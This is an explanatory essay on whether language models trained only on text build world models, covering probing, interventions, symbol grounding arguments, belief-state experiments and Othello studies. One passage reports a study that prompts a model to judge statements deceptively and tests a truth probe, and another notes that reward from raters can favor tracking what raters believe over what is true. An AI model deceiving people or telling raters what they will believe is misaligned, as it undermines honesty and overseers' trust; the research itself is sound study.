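# What models trained on text learn about the world without bodily experience

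## What would it mean for a model trained on text to know about the world?

A language model is a neural network that computes how likely each possible next piece of text is, given the text so far. ChatGPT and Claude run on such models. The models are first trained on an enormous body of writing, most of it about the world, including cities, weather, recipes, broken machines, and quarrels between neighbors. After training, they can often answer questions about these subjects correctly.

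Researchers disagree about what produces the answers. The network may have stored a vast number of word patterns and put together the ones that fit, or it may have learned some representation of the places, objects and people that the text is about. Melanie Mitchell's *LLMs and World Models, Part 1* (2025) cites a 2022 survey in which language researchers split almost evenly on whether a model trained only on text could ever understand language in a non-trivial way. Part of that disagreement is philosophical and concerns what meaning is, but much of it is about what happens inside particular networks, which experiments can address.

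### Predicting the next token

Before training, software cuts the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. Given "The cat is on the", an example from Millière and Buckner's *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models, Part I* (2024), the network assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. These probabilities are useless at first because the network's adjustable numbers, called parameters, start out random. The training program then looks up the token that came next in the text, say "mat", and shifts each parameter slightly in the direction that makes "mat" more probable. After billions of such steps on encyclopedias, books, web pages and computer code, the network becomes good at continuing text that wasn't in its training data. It gives "mat" or "sofa" a much higher probability than "soup". The probabilities alone don't show whether this reflects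 anything about cats or only something about sentences containing "cat".

Researchers call this phase pretraining. A pretrained model will continue a conspiracy theorist's essay about birds as readily as an ornithologist's, because it was trained only to predict the next token. Post-training then turns it into an assistant or agent. In one common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rank responses to the same request, and a second model learns to predict their rankings. The training program then adjusts the language model toward responses that the second model scores highly.

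The network represents each token as a list of numbers, which passes through a series of layers. Each layer combines the list with information from earlier tokens, transforms the result, and passes it on. These lists are called activations. They change with each input, while the parameters stay fixed after training. So if the network carries any information about the cat while it processes the sentence, an investigator should look for it in the activations.

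### What a child has and the model lacks

A child who learns the word "hot" has usually touched something hot. A text-trained model has no senses or body, and during pretraining it never acts and observes the result. It predicts each token, but its predictions don't change the text that follows. A child who drops a cup, or asks for one, sees what happens. Millière and Buckner describe human learning as "much more interactive, iterative, grounded, and embodied". The model does have one large advantage, since it typically receives orders of magnitude more language than any child hears.

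This difference shows in how language models and children learn words. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues of research on the insides of neural networks, reports that language models acquire words in an order that depends mainly on how frequent the words are. For children, the order also depends on other factors, including how concrete a word is. This evidence about the order of learning doesn't settle what models and children eventually learn.

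The contrast with a child applies less to today's commercial systems than to those of a few years ago. Most leading models of 2026 also train on images, and reinforcement learning adjusts them according to the results of actions they try, such as running a program. Researchers who want to know what text alone can teach therefore work mainly with pretrained models or with research models whose training data they control.

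### Two senses of "world model"

An internal representation of how things stand is usually called a "world model", but people use the term for very different things. *Agentic World Modeling* (2026), a review of the subject, warns that papers reporting strong progress under one meaning of the term may not be comparable under another.

In the weak sense, a network has a world model if a simple procedure can recover information about some part of the world from its activations. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, illustrate this with a robot vacuum cleaner. Its network turns camera images into motor commands, and an observer could use the activations in between to work out where the robot is on a floor plan. The floor plan leaves out nearly everything about the living room, but a model is supposed to be simpler than the thing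 it models.

They insist on a simple recovery procedure because a complicated one could compute the information itself instead of reading it from the network. They also exclude trivial cases. If the same procedure recovers the information equally well from the raw input, the network has contributed nothing. And if a network's task is to label reviews as positive or negative, it is unsurprising that it represents the reviewer's mood.

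In the strong sense, a world model is a state that the network updates by rules when something happens and then uses to make predictions. Suppose the text goes on to say that someone carries the cat into the kitchen. If the network has only a weak world model, one might still recover from its activations that the cat was on the mat. A network with a strong world model would change the cat's represented location to the kitchen and use the new location to predict later sentences.

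Jacob Andreas, a computer scientist at MIT, arranged the cases in between on a scale, which Mitchell explains with the solar system. At the bottom is a lookup table, a fixed list of questions with their answers. A map can also answer questions that nobody put on the list, such as which planet is closest to the Sun. An orrery, a mechanical model with moving planets, also shows where the planets will be relative to one another tomorrow. Only a simulator that includes gravity can show what would happen to the Earth's orbit if the Sun were five percent heavier. Mitchell placed representations that come from simple word co-occurrence at the level of maps, and a language model's ability to track who is doing what in a story nearer to the orrery. In 2025 she knew of little evidence for detailed simulators in language models. Some researchers now state which level they mean. *Few-Shot Demonstrations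 Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (2026), for instance, claims that models use something like a map, and explicitly does not claim that they use an orrery or a simulator.

*Beyond World Models* (2025) doubts that even a simulator would automatically amount to understanding, and points out that neither term has an agreed definition. Asking about world models is useful in practice because researchers can test for them without settling what understanding is.

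### Correct answers

Evidence for a world model comes in three grades: correct answers, properties that can be decoded from activations, and interventions that change behavior as predicted. Correct answers are the easiest to collect but the weakest evidence, because very different mechanisms can produce the same answers. Li and colleagues note that one could write a program that predicts every position in tic-tac-toe from a stored list of move sequences. It would be unhelpful to say that this program has a model of the game.

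Trained networks also learn shortcuts. Mitchell recalls one that learned to classify photographs of skin lesions as benign or malignant, and did well on photographs like those it had trained on. Its developers then noticed that it tended to label a lesion malignant if there was a ruler in the picture. In their data, malignant lesions were more likely to appear beside rulers.

Questions used to test a language model may also appear in its training data. Millière and Buckner's *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models, Part II* (2024) cites evidence that GPT-4's training data included solutions to problems from the programming contest Codeforces, and that the model did much worse on problems from outside that data. Correct answers to new questions are therefore stronger evidence of knowledge than correct answers to questions the model was trained on. Mistakes also need careful interpretation,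 because a system can have an ability and still fail to show it on a particular test.

### Decodable properties: a probe on two numbers

A probe is a small classifier or regression that a researcher trains to predict some property from a network's activations. The network itself stays as it was. Suppose a tiny network completes sentences such as "In Toronto most people speak", and that at one of its layers it has just two numbers for the city. (A large language model has thousands per token.) The activations might look like this:

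| City | Activations | Hemisphere | Network's next word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toronto | (3, 2) | north | English |
| Madrid | (3, −2) | north | Spanish |
| Sydney | (−3, 2) | south | English |
| Lima | (−3, −2) | south | Spanish |

The researcher wants to know whether the activations hold information about the hemisphere. A linear probe multiplies each number by a weight and adds the results:

$$\text{score} = w_1 a_1 + w_2 a_2 + b$$

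A score above zero means "north", and one below zero means "south". Training the probe means finding values of $w_1$, $w_2$ and $b$ that give the right label for cities whose hemisphere the researcher already knows. Here $w_1 = 1$, $w_2 = 0$ and $b = 0$ work, since Toronto and Madrid score 3, and Sydney and Lima score −3. Dublin, which was not used in training, has activations (2.5, 1.8) and scores 2.5, so the probe correctly labels it "north" and the hemisphere is decodable.

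Suppose the network's remaining layers compute the next word from the second number alone, giving "English" if it is positive and "Spanish" if it is negative. If we change Toronto's first number from 3 to −3, the probe's classification changes to "south", but the network still outputs "English". If we instead change the second number from 2 to −2, the network outputs "Spanish", but the probe still classifies Toronto as "north". The probe classified every city correctly using a number that had no effect on the network's output.

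Li and colleagues point out that, more generally, a world model can sit in one part of the activations while the output depends only on another part. They think this could easily happen in practice, because with enough numbers to combine, some weighted sum is likely to match some simple fact about the world. The information may be left over from earlier processing, or it may be used for other inputs. The toy network's hemisphere number, for example, could matter a great deal in a sentence about the weather in December. Millière and Buckner compare probing to throwing block letters into a pond and working out the word from the ripples. This might work with good enough equipment, but nobody would conclude that the pond represents the word.

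A probe can also succeed by picking up something correlated with the property in question, as word frequency is correlated with part of speech. If the probe is itself a flexible network, it may compute the property from partial information. Barez and colleagues recommend simple probes and a control task, in which the same kind of probe is trained on random labels. The figure to report is the difference between the two accuracies. A probe that scored 95 percent on the real labels and 90 percent on the random ones would show very little. A low score is also inconclusive, since the information may be there in a form that the probe cannot extract.

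### Interventions

The edits to Toronto's two numbers were interventions: change something inside the network and observe what follows. With a real network a common procedure is to remove whatever the probe relies on. If $h$ is the list of activations and $w$ the list of the probe's weights, the edited activations are

$$\tilde{h} = h - \frac{h \cdot w}{\lVert w \rVert^2}\, w$$

In the toy case $w$ is (1, 0), so Toronto's (3, 2) becomes (0, 2). The probe no longer has any information to use, but the network works as before. Belinkov's review *Probing Classifiers* (2021) describes the same outcome in language models, where removing a property that a probe had predicted with high accuracy did not necessarily reduce performance much.

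Another procedure, activation patching, copies activations from a model's run on one input into its run on another. The researcher runs the model on "The capital of France is" and saves the activations, then runs it on "The capital of Germany is" and replaces one component's activation with the saved one. If the answer changes from "Berlin" to "Paris", that component carried information that the answer depends on.

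In an early success, developers trained a network to predict the next character of Amazon reviews and found a single unit whose activation tracked whether a review was favorable. The network wrote negative text when they held this unit at zero and positive text when they held it at one, which shows that the unit's value affects the output. Li and colleagues count this as a very small world model, in which one number represents the reviewer's mood.

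In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) measured how much the information a probe can decode from Google's Gemma-2-9B differs from the information the model uses. They gave the model factual statements, told it to judge them deceptively, and examined an existing probe for truth. They split the activations into thousands of components, then ranked them by how closely each aligned with the probe and, separately, by how sensitive the model's True/False output was to each. The tops of the two rankings shared only about 12 percent of their components. Removing components that ranked high in both flipped between 13 and 27 percent of the answers, depending on how many they removed. Removing components that ranked high only in the probe's ranking flipped 6 percent, and removing random ones flipped 1 percent. When they ranked the components on half of the statements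 and tested on the other half, the gap shrank to 12 percent against 8.5, so I trust the direction of this result more than its size.

How well a probe can read information from a model's activations doesn't always match how much those activations affect the model's output. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found this in image models that count objects. In the final layer, a probe could read the count accurately from some activations, but replacing them no longer affected the prediction. In middle layers, replacing activations flipped the prediction even where probes recovered little about the count.

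Interventions have their own weaknesses. If an edit changes nothing, the network may hold a second copy of the information elsewhere. If the edit does change the output, it may simply have damaged the network. An edit supports the hypothesis only if the output changes in the way the hypothesis predicts. Millière and Buckner also require that a representation be capable of being wrong. An edit that makes the activations encode a falsehood should lead the model to behave as though the falsehood were true.

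Showing that a model has a world model in the strong sense takes more than that. The researcher has to alter the represented state, have the model continue the text, and check that later predictions follow from the altered state by the rules of the domain. This is hard to do for kitchens and cats, whose rules nobody has written down in full, which is why so much of the early work used board games such as Othello.

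## Can text alone carry enough information about the world?

Probes and interventions can reveal what a network has learned about kitchens and cats. According to an older argument, a network trained only on text can't have learned anything about them, because text doesn't contain the information it would need. If that is right, even very good test results must have some other explanation.

### The dictionary and the octopus

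The best-known early version is a thought experiment by the psychologist Stevan Harnad, in *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990). Suppose you had to learn Chinese using only a dictionary that defines Chinese words in Chinese. Harnad thought this would be difficult for someone who already speaks another language, though codebreakers have managed something similar by relying on their first language and their experience of the world. He thought it would be impossible for someone with no first language, because each definition would lead only to more symbols and never to the things they refer to.

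Harnad was criticizing the AI of his day, in which programs manipulated symbols by explicit rules that depended only on the symbols' shapes. A person can interpret such a program's output as being about horses, but the meaning comes from the person, as it does with the words in a book. The symbol grounding problem is to explain how symbols could be about anything without a person to interpret them.

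Harnad's own answer relied on the senses. A system would first form internal copies of the shapes that horses cast on its sensors, which would let it tell one horse from another. It would then learn which features separate horses from mules and donkeys, and attach the name "horse" to whatever has those features. It could learn further words from descriptions that use words already grounded in this way. Harnad expected neural networks to learn the features, but a network that receives only text has no sensory input from which to learn them.

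*Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding), by Bender and Koller (2020), updated the argument for language models. It imagines two English speakers, A and B, who live on separate islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus that has never seen the islands taps the cable. It knows no English but is good at statistics, and in time it learns to predict B's replies. Then it cuts the cable and answers A itself. It handles small talk well, and when A sends instructions for a coconut catapult, it passes for B by replying "Cool idea, great job!", which B often said on similar occasions. But when a bear attacks and A, holding a couple of sticks, asks how to make a weapon, the octopus doesn't know what sticks or bears are and can't give a useful answer.

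The argument behind the story has three premises:

1. Meaning is a relation between an expression and something outside language. Bender and Koller choose the speaker's communicative intent, that is, what the speaker wants to get across. A listener understands an utterance by working out the intent from the words.
2. A language model's training data contain only form, meaning the words themselves as marks or bytes.
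3. Form alone doesn't provide enough signal to learn how form relates to meaning, however much of it there is.

It follows that a system trained only on form can't learn meaning. Most of the dispute is about the third premise, since the first is a reasonable definition and the second is true by definition for text-trained models.

Bender and Koller also predicted that the octopus would eventually give itself away. When they gave GPT-2, a language model from 2019, the message about the bear and the sticks, it produced "You're not going to get away with this!" But the prediction has held up poorly, since later models usually give sensible advice on such questions. Bender and Koller had reasoned that people constantly say new things about a changing world, so the octopus would have to memorize infinitely many replies. However, an octopus that had never seen a coconut could also answer new questions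 if it had worked out from the messages how ropes, sticks and levers behave. The third premise concerns whether messages contain enough information for that, so it needs independent support.

Some of the evidence offered that text alone is not enough comes from studies of children. Dutch children who choose to watch German television don't learn German from it. In another study, infants learned to distinguish the sounds of Mandarin from a person who interacted with them, but not from television or radio. These findings are good evidence about how children learn, but weaker evidence about a system that learns by a different method from far more language.

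### What assertions can teach

Bender and Koller's programming example is easier to analyze than the octopus. They describe training a language model on all the Java code on GitHub, a code-sharing site, and then asking it to run a program. The code doesn't come with sample inputs and outputs, so they think the model has no way to learn what running a program does. Colleagues objected that public code includes unit tests, short checks in which a programmer writes down what the result should be. Bender and Koller replied that a learner could use the tests only if its developer had equipped it to recognize and interpret them, which would amount to partial grounding.

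Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues (2021) turned this disagreement into a mathematical question in *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form*. An assertion, as they use the term, shows the learner whether two expressions have the same value in a given context, as in the Python line `x = 3; assert x == 3`. Programmers mostly write assertions that hold, so a large body of code provides indirect evidence about values. English has similar sentences, such as "This cat is the cat that Mary owns", which identifies one animal in two ways.

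To find the limits of such evidence, they gave the learner more than any real text could. It may ask about any two expressions in any context, and an oracle always answers correctly. Write $v(e, \kappa)$ for the value of expression $e$ in context $\kappa$. The oracle computes

$$
\aleph(e, e' \mid \kappa) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } v(e,\kappa) = v(e',\kappa) \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}
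$$

The learner emulates a language if it can do without the oracle after a finite number of questions about each expression. More exactly, a program $\mu$ uses the oracle to build a representation of each expression, and a second program $\delta$, which has no access to the oracle, compares two representations. Emulation succeeds if, for every context and every pair of expressions that are valid in it,

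$$
v(e,\kappa) = v(e',\kappa) \iff \delta\big(\mu(e), \mu(e') \mid \kappa\big)
$$

The representations only have to match in the cases where the values match, and don't have to resemble the values themselves. The learner must also produce such representations for every language in a class, because it doesn't know in advance which one it is learning.

Merrill and colleagues proved that emulation is possible when every expression has the same value wherever it occurs, as in plain arithmetic. In their simple but very slow method, the learner goes through all possible strings in a fixed order, uses the oracle to check whether each one equals the target, and stops at the first that does. For "2+2" and "1+3" it stops at "4", so both get the same representation. This groups the expressions correctly without connecting "4" to four objects.

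Emulation can become impossible when an expression's value depends on context. The proof uses a small family of Python programs. Each program contains a number $n$ that the learner can see and a function `leq()` that returns whether $n < M$. $M$, which may be infinite, is fixed for the whole language but unknown to the learner. The learner has to represent `leq()` and `True` so that $\delta$ can determine, for any $n$, whether they have the same value.

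Suppose $M$ is infinite. The learner queries the oracle at $n = 1$, $n = 50$ and $n = 1000$, and each time the answer is that `leq()` equals `True`. The answers would be the same if $M$ were 1001, so the learner would build the same representations. But at $n = 1001$ the function returns `False` in one language and `True` in the other, so $\delta$ must be wrong for one of the languages. More queries don't help, because for any finite number of them there is a finite $M$ larger than every $n$ queried, which makes the task uncomputable.

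This impossibility result is real, but I don't think it gives the third premise much support. Someone who ran the programs for every $n$ up to 1000 and saw `True` each time would be in the same position as the learner. The difficulty comes from demanding certainty about infinitely many cases after finitely many observations, and direct experience doesn't remove it. The task becomes easy if $n$ has an upper limit, because the learner can then find out all it needs about $M$ by repeatedly halving the range. For $n$ up to a million, about 20 questions are enough.

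Merrill and colleagues don't claim to have proved anything about natural language. In their setting, an expression's value depends only on the surrounding text, but the meaning of an English word like "that" may depend on what someone is pointing at. They think this would make learning harder. On the other hand, their definition allows no errors, and people who understand English make plenty. They leave open what would happen under a definition that requires the learner only to be right with high probability, which would be closer to what language models do.

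### What makes a word refer to something

Millière and Buckner note that critics often conflate Bender and Koller's octopus argument with Harnad's. Bender and Koller ask whether anyone could learn meaning from form. Harnad asks what connects a symbol inside a system to the thing it stands for, and his question remains open even if a model answers every question about coconuts correctly.

Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, take up Harnad's question for networks that compute with lists of numbers instead of symbols. They begin by separating five things that researchers call "grounding":

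| Kind of grounding | What it connects the word "dog" to |
|---|---|
| Referential | dogs |
| Sensorimotor | stored sights, sounds and movements involving dogs |
| Relational | other words, such as "pet" and "furry" |
| Communicative | what the other speaker means by "dog" |
| Epistemic | a database of facts about dogs |

Only referential grounding connects a representation to the animals themselves. The other kinds connect one representation to another, so they don't explain what makes the stored image or the database entry about dogs. Harnad's solution has the same gap, because something must also make an internal copy of a horse's shape represent a horse. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'*, accepts that only referential grounding matters here but holds that the problem remains unsolved.

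Coelho Mollo and Millière imagine implants that record everything millions of people see, hear and do from birth, and a network that learns to predict how these recordings continue. The network would have as much sensorimotor grounding as one could wish for, but no more direct contact with the world than a language model has, since both learn to continue records that people left behind.

Their positive account comes from philosophical theories of how brain states can be about things. An internal state refers to something if it meets two conditions. First, it must carry information about the thing, perhaps through a long chain of causes, as smoke carries information about fire. Second, evolution, learning or training must have kept the state because carrying that information was useful. The second condition is meant to explain error. Certain neurons in the visual system have the function of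 detecting edges because natural selection favored animals in which they did so. A neuron that fires without an edge is therefore performing its function badly, whereas smoke can't make a mistake because it has no function.

Language models meet the first condition through the people who wrote the text. Most people have never been near enriched uranium and know of it only from others, but their thoughts are still about uranium. On this view, a language model is connected to uranium in the same indirect way. The structure of text also reflects the world. For example, people tend to report events in the order they happened, as in "Veni, vidi, vici".

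For the second condition, Coelho Mollo and Millière rely mainly on post-training. When human raters reward true answers, training favors internal states that help produce them, and whether an answer is true depends on the world. Coelho Mollo and Millière are more tentative about pretraining alone. Their best candidates are narrow domains such as board games, where predicting legal moves may favor states that track the board.

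On this account, a model needs neither a body nor several senses for its internal states to refer to things in the world, and having them isn't enough. An early robot called SayCan used a language model to break requests like "bring me an apple" into steps. The robot moved through a real kitchen, but its successes and failures didn't change the language model, so they couldn't make the model's internal states refer to anything new. In a 2026 summary of their argument, Coelho Mollo and Millière contrast SayCan with newer robot models whose training does depend on the results of their actions.

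The comparison with learning about uranium from a book is limited, because a person who does so has handled other metals, whereas everything a text-trained model learns comes from testimony. Coelho Mollo and Millière acknowledge that this difference is substantial. The second condition faces a harder test, which the philosopher Jerry Fodor called the disjunction problem. Suppose an animal has an internal state that is usually triggered by dogs but also by a fox at dusk. One could say that the state represents dogs and is wrong about the fox, or that it represents "dog or fox at dusk" and is never wrong. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that any theory of representation must deal with this problem.

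The history of selection is supposed to determine what a state represents, but a chatbot's training history doesn't clearly favor the view that its state is about the world. Raters reward answers they believe are true, so a state that tracks what is true and a state that tracks what raters will believe lead to the same reward whenever the raters are right. When the raters are wrong, the second leads to more reward. The argument that the state is about the world is stronger when something other than a rater's opinion determines the reward, such as whether a program runs.

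Defining reference by history also has an odd consequence. Philosophers illustrate it with Swampman, an imaginary being that comes into existence by chance as an exact physical copy of a person. Swampman has no past, so on a strictly historical theory its thoughts aren't about anything. Similarly, if someone typing random numbers happened to reproduce the parameters of a trained language model, the copy would give exactly the same answers, but its states would refer to nothing. This may be acceptable as a theory of reference, but it means that reference, so defined, makes no difference to what the model can do.

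Two readers of the 2026 summary objected that a thermometer also tracks temperature without understanding it, and that engineers tune the internal states of simple industrial controllers because those states guide successful behavior. The thermometer isn't a counterexample, because Coelho Mollo and Millière claim only that a model's states can be about things, and they say explicitly that this doesn't amount to understanding. The controller is a harder case, because by their criterion its states would seem to refer too. If so, reference is a more modest achievement than the octopus debate suggests.

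### Why prediction can require tracking hidden causes

Whether text alone can carry enough information about the world is a separate question from reference. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, said in 2023 that predicting the next token well means understanding the reality that produced it.

Suppose someone writes one word in a diary each day, either "umbrella" or "hat". The weather is either rainy or dry, and it stays the same from one day to the next with probability 0.9. The diary never mentions it. On a rainy day the diarist writes "umbrella" with probability 0.8, and on a dry day with probability 0.1. A model sees only the diary and has to predict the next word.

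Start with even odds of rain. If the first word is "umbrella", Bayes' rule gives the probability that it was raining:

$$
\frac{0.5 \times 0.8}{0.5 \times 0.8 + 0.5 \times 0.1} = 0.889
$$

The weather may change overnight, so the probability of rain on the next day is

$$
0.889 \times 0.9 + 0.111 \times 0.1 = 0.811
$$

and the probability that the next word is "umbrella" is

$$
0.811 \times 0.8 + 0.189 \times 0.1 = 0.668
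$$

The calculation uses the probability of rain, although the diary never mentions rain. Just counting umbrellas would give worse predictions because it ignores word order. The probability of another "umbrella" is 0.443 after "umbrella, hat" but 0.575 after "hat, umbrella", because the later word is better evidence of the current weather. A model that updates its probability of rain after each word needs nothing else from the diary, however long the diary gets. Such a probability distribution over the hidden states is called a belief state.

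The same update works for any number of hidden states. Let $\eta$ be the list of their current probabilities, and let $T^{(x)}$ be a table with the probability, for each pair of states, of producing the word $x$ and moving from one state to the other. After the word $x$ the new belief state is

$$
\eta' = \frac{\eta\, T^{(x)}}{\eta\, T^{(x)} \mathbf{1}}
$$

where multiplying by $\mathbf{1}$ adds up the entries, so that the new probabilities sum to one. For "umbrella" the table has the rows (0.72, 0.08) and (0.01, 0.09), with rain first. Even odds become (0.365, 0.085), and dividing by their sum, 0.45, gives a 0.811 probability of rain, as before.

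A network doesn't get these tables, so it has to learn from many diaries how the weather behaves, and then work out from each new diary what the weather currently is. *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) tested whether networks do this. The researchers trained small transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, on sequences from artificial processes with known hidden states, and looked for the belief states in the activations.

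One process had three hidden states and three tokens. Each belief state is a point in a triangle whose corners represent certainty about one hidden state. The belief states for all possible sequences form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at smaller and smaller scales. Shai and colleagues fitted a linear probe to predict the three probabilities from the 64 activations at the network's last layer, and the predictions formed the same fractal. It emerged gradually during training. It also appeared when they fitted the probe on 20 percent of the data and plotted the other 80 percent. When they shuffled the belief states among the inputs, the probe mapped everything to the center of the triangle, so the pattern didn't come from the fitting procedure.

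A second process repeats a cycle of three bits. The first two are random, and the third is 1 if they differ and 0 if they are the same. The first bit therefore doesn't help the network predict the second, but the network needs it to predict the third. The experiment tests whether training only on next-token prediction makes a network retain information that is useful only for later predictions.

Shai and colleagues compared the distances between belief states in the network with the theoretical distances and found a close match, with an $R^2$ of 0.95 (1 would be perfect). Differences in next-token predictions accounted for much less, with an $R^2$ of 0.31. No single layer represented the belief states well, and the probe succeeded only when it used all layers together.

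These results show that belief states can be decoded, but Shai and colleagues didn't test how the network updates them. The theory also didn't guarantee that a linear probe would work, since another researcher built a transformer by hand that solves the three-bit task perfectly without a linear layout.

Bayes' rule updates on words one at a time, while a transformer looks back at all earlier tokens at once, through a mechanism called attention. Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, found that attention computes an approximation of the Bayesian update. It starts from the long-run probabilities and adds a separate correction for each earlier token, smaller for tokens further back. In the diary, two umbrellas in a row would add 0.389 for today's and 0.311 for yesterday's to the starting value of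 0.5. The total is 1.2, which is too large to be a probability, and the correct value is 0.972. The next part of the network then converts these sums into something close to the correct belief states.

Piotrowski and colleagues used this account to derive how strongly the network should attend to each earlier token, and the attention patterns in trained networks largely matched. They also predicted that one attention unit wouldn't be enough for processes in which a token's influence alternates between positive and negative, because attention weights can't be negative. Networks with one unit performed worse on such processes, and adding a second unit fixed the problem. These results are better evidence than a probe alone, but they come from small networks and one family of three-state processes.

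Natural language is much more complicated than the processes in the experiments by Shai and colleagues, which used at most five hidden states and three tokens. The belief states for real text would need far more numbers than a network has activations. If language models represent these belief states at all, they must compress them, and nobody knows in general which information they keep.

### What text can't reveal

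Even a perfect predictor can recover only the differences in the world that change the probabilities of future text. Suppose some rain is drizzle and some is a downpour, but both last equally long and the diarist takes the umbrella equally often in either. The diary would then contain no information about which kind of rain fell, however long the diary was. The model also couldn't tell rain from fierce sun if the diarist used the umbrella for shade and the probabilities stayed the same. Shai and colleagues point out that infinitely many hidden processes can produce exactly the same sequences. A predictor can learn only the structure those processes share.

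Real text rules out many of these alternatives, because people also write about puddles, wet shoes and canceled picnics. An explanation involving fierce sun would have to fit those details too. Researchers can measure how much information text contains about colors or sounds, and people may be able to discover some facts only by acting and seeing what happens. But if meaning includes knowing how things in the world behave, the third premise is too strong as a claim about all meaning and any amount of text, since even the diary alone contains information about something it never mentions.

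A model may still not learn all the information in the text. A finite network trained for a finite time can learn a shortcut instead. In the diary, a model could learn only that "umbrella" follows "umbrella" with probability 0.668 and follows "hat" with probability 0.272. Predicting from the last word alone in this way gives most of the improvement in prediction that the whole diary allows. But after a week of "hat" and then one "umbrella", the true probability of another "umbrella" is only 0.468, not the 0.668 the model predicts. A researcher who looked only at average accuracy could easily miss this error.

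## Do networks trained on game moves or routes reconstruct the board or the map?

Shortcuts are easier to detect when a network learns a board game, because a short program can compute the exact position and all legal next moves after any list of moves. Researchers can train a network on the lists alone, then compare what it has learned with the program's results.

Most of this work uses Othello, a game in which two players take turns placing black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board that starts with four discs in the center. A move is legal only if it traps a straight line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another disc of the mover's color. The trapped discs then change color. A disc can change color many times, so the list of moves doesn't directly show who holds a square. There are also far too many possible games for a network to memorize.

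### Recovering the board from the moves

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained small transformers to predict the next move in Othello. Each of the 60 playable squares was one token, and nothing in the input indicated that B4 and C4 are neighbors, or that there is a board at all. One network learned from about 140,000 championship games, another from 20 million games of random legal moves. The first network's top choice was illegal 5.17 percent of the time and the second's 0.01 percent, compared with 93.29 percent for an untrained network. Memorized games can't explain this, because when the researchers left out of training every game that opened with C5, one of the four possible first moves, the error rate on unseen games was 0.02 percent.

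They then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes got at least 20 percent of squares wrong, not much better than the roughly 27 percent on an untrained network. Small nonlinear probes got only 1.7 percent wrong on the synthetic network and 9.4 percent on the championship network. They still got about 26 percent wrong on an untrained network, so their accuracy on the trained networks depended on what those networks had learned.

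The researchers picked one disc and adjusted the network's activations until the probe's output for that disc switched to the opposite color. Later layers partly restored the original color, so they repeated the edit at each of those layers. If the altered board had eight legal moves, they took the network's eight top-ranked moves and counted the illegal moves included and the legal moves left out. The average was 0.12 errors per position, compared with 2.68 for the unedited network's predictions. On positions that no legal game can reach, and that therefore couldn't have occurred in training, it was 0.06 compared with 2.59. In both cases, the edited network's predictions closely matched the moves that the rules of Othello allow on the altered board.

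### "Mine" and "yours"

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that linear probes worked well when each disc was labelled as the current player's or the opponent's. These probes got up to 99.6 percent of squares right, compared with about 75 percent when the labels were black and white. The earlier linear probes had failed because of their labels, though their failure had suggested that the network stored the board in a complicated form.

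A linear probe can fail with one set of labels and succeed with another. Suppose the network stores a number $a$ that is 1 if the current player holds a square and −1 if the opponent does, and a number $t$ that is 1 on Black's turn and −1 on White's. The disc on that square is black when $a$ and $t$ are equal. A linear probe for "black" computes a score $w_1 a + w_2 t + b$, which must be positive when $(a, t)$ is $(1, 1)$ or $(-1, -1)$. Those two scores add up to $2b$, so $b$ must be positive. The score must be negative for $(1, -1)$ and $(-1, 1)$, and those two scores also add up to $2b$, so $b$ must be negative. No choice of weights meets both conditions, but a linear probe for "mine" could read $a$ alone. Recording whether the current player or the opponent holds each square also suits the game, since the same rules apply to both players.

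The right labels also made editing simpler. Nanda and colleagues changed a disc's owner by adding one fixed list of numbers to the activations at each layer, which left 0.10 errors per position. They also erased discs, which left 0.02 errors, compared with 2.73 without the edit.

The decoded board doesn't explain everything the network does. From about the middle of the game, the network increasingly found the correct legal moves in an earlier layer than the first where a probe could decode the correct board. This still happened when Nanda and colleagues checked only the squares that made those moves legal. But edits to the decoded board kept working late in the game, so Nanda and colleagues suggest that the network has more than one way of finding legal moves.

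In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) repeated the training with seven language models, including Llama 2 and Mistral. When predicting a single move, every model had an error rate below 0.1 percent after training on all the synthetic games, and between 3.3 and 13.7 percent after training on all the championship games. Error rates for predicting two moves in a row were higher, at 3 to 6 percent on synthetic games and 22 to 37 percent on championship games.

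Yuan and Søgaard also fitted mappings between the activations of different models and found them very similar. They consider this better evidence than probes that the models learned the board. But the models they compared had trained on only 20,000 games. On synthetic games, such models still chose an illegal move 27 to 38 percent of the time. The activations may be similar because the models had all learned the same incomplete regularities.

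### Many local rules instead of one procedure

A programmer would find legal moves with one procedure that works for every square and direction. It starts at an empty square, moves in a straight line across the opponent's discs, and checks whether one of the player's own discs comes next. A network could instead have a separate rule for each case, such as "if C1 is empty, D2 is theirs and E3 is mine, then C1 is legal". There are 960 such rules, one for each line of three to eight squares in each direction, excluding lines that start on the four center squares, which are never empty.

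Given the correct board, a complete set of these rules would find the same legal moves as the general procedure. But if some rules are missing or only roughly right, the network fails on particular lines and does well on others. It also couldn't apply its rules for one corner to another corner or to a larger board.

Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, looked for local rules in the network trained on synthetic games. For each neuron, a single unit within a layer, they fitted a decision tree that predicts the neuron's activation from at most four yes-or-no questions about the game. In one of the later layers, the trees explained more than 70 percent of the variation in activation for 913 of the 2,048 neurons.

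They then switched off the neurons that matched one particular pattern, such as a diagonal that makes a certain move legal. Outside the center of the board, the move lost at least nine tenths of its probability in 34 percent of positions where that pattern made it legal, compared with only 8 percent where a different pattern did. The neurons therefore do roughly what their rules describe, but in most positions something else in the network kept the move fairly likely.

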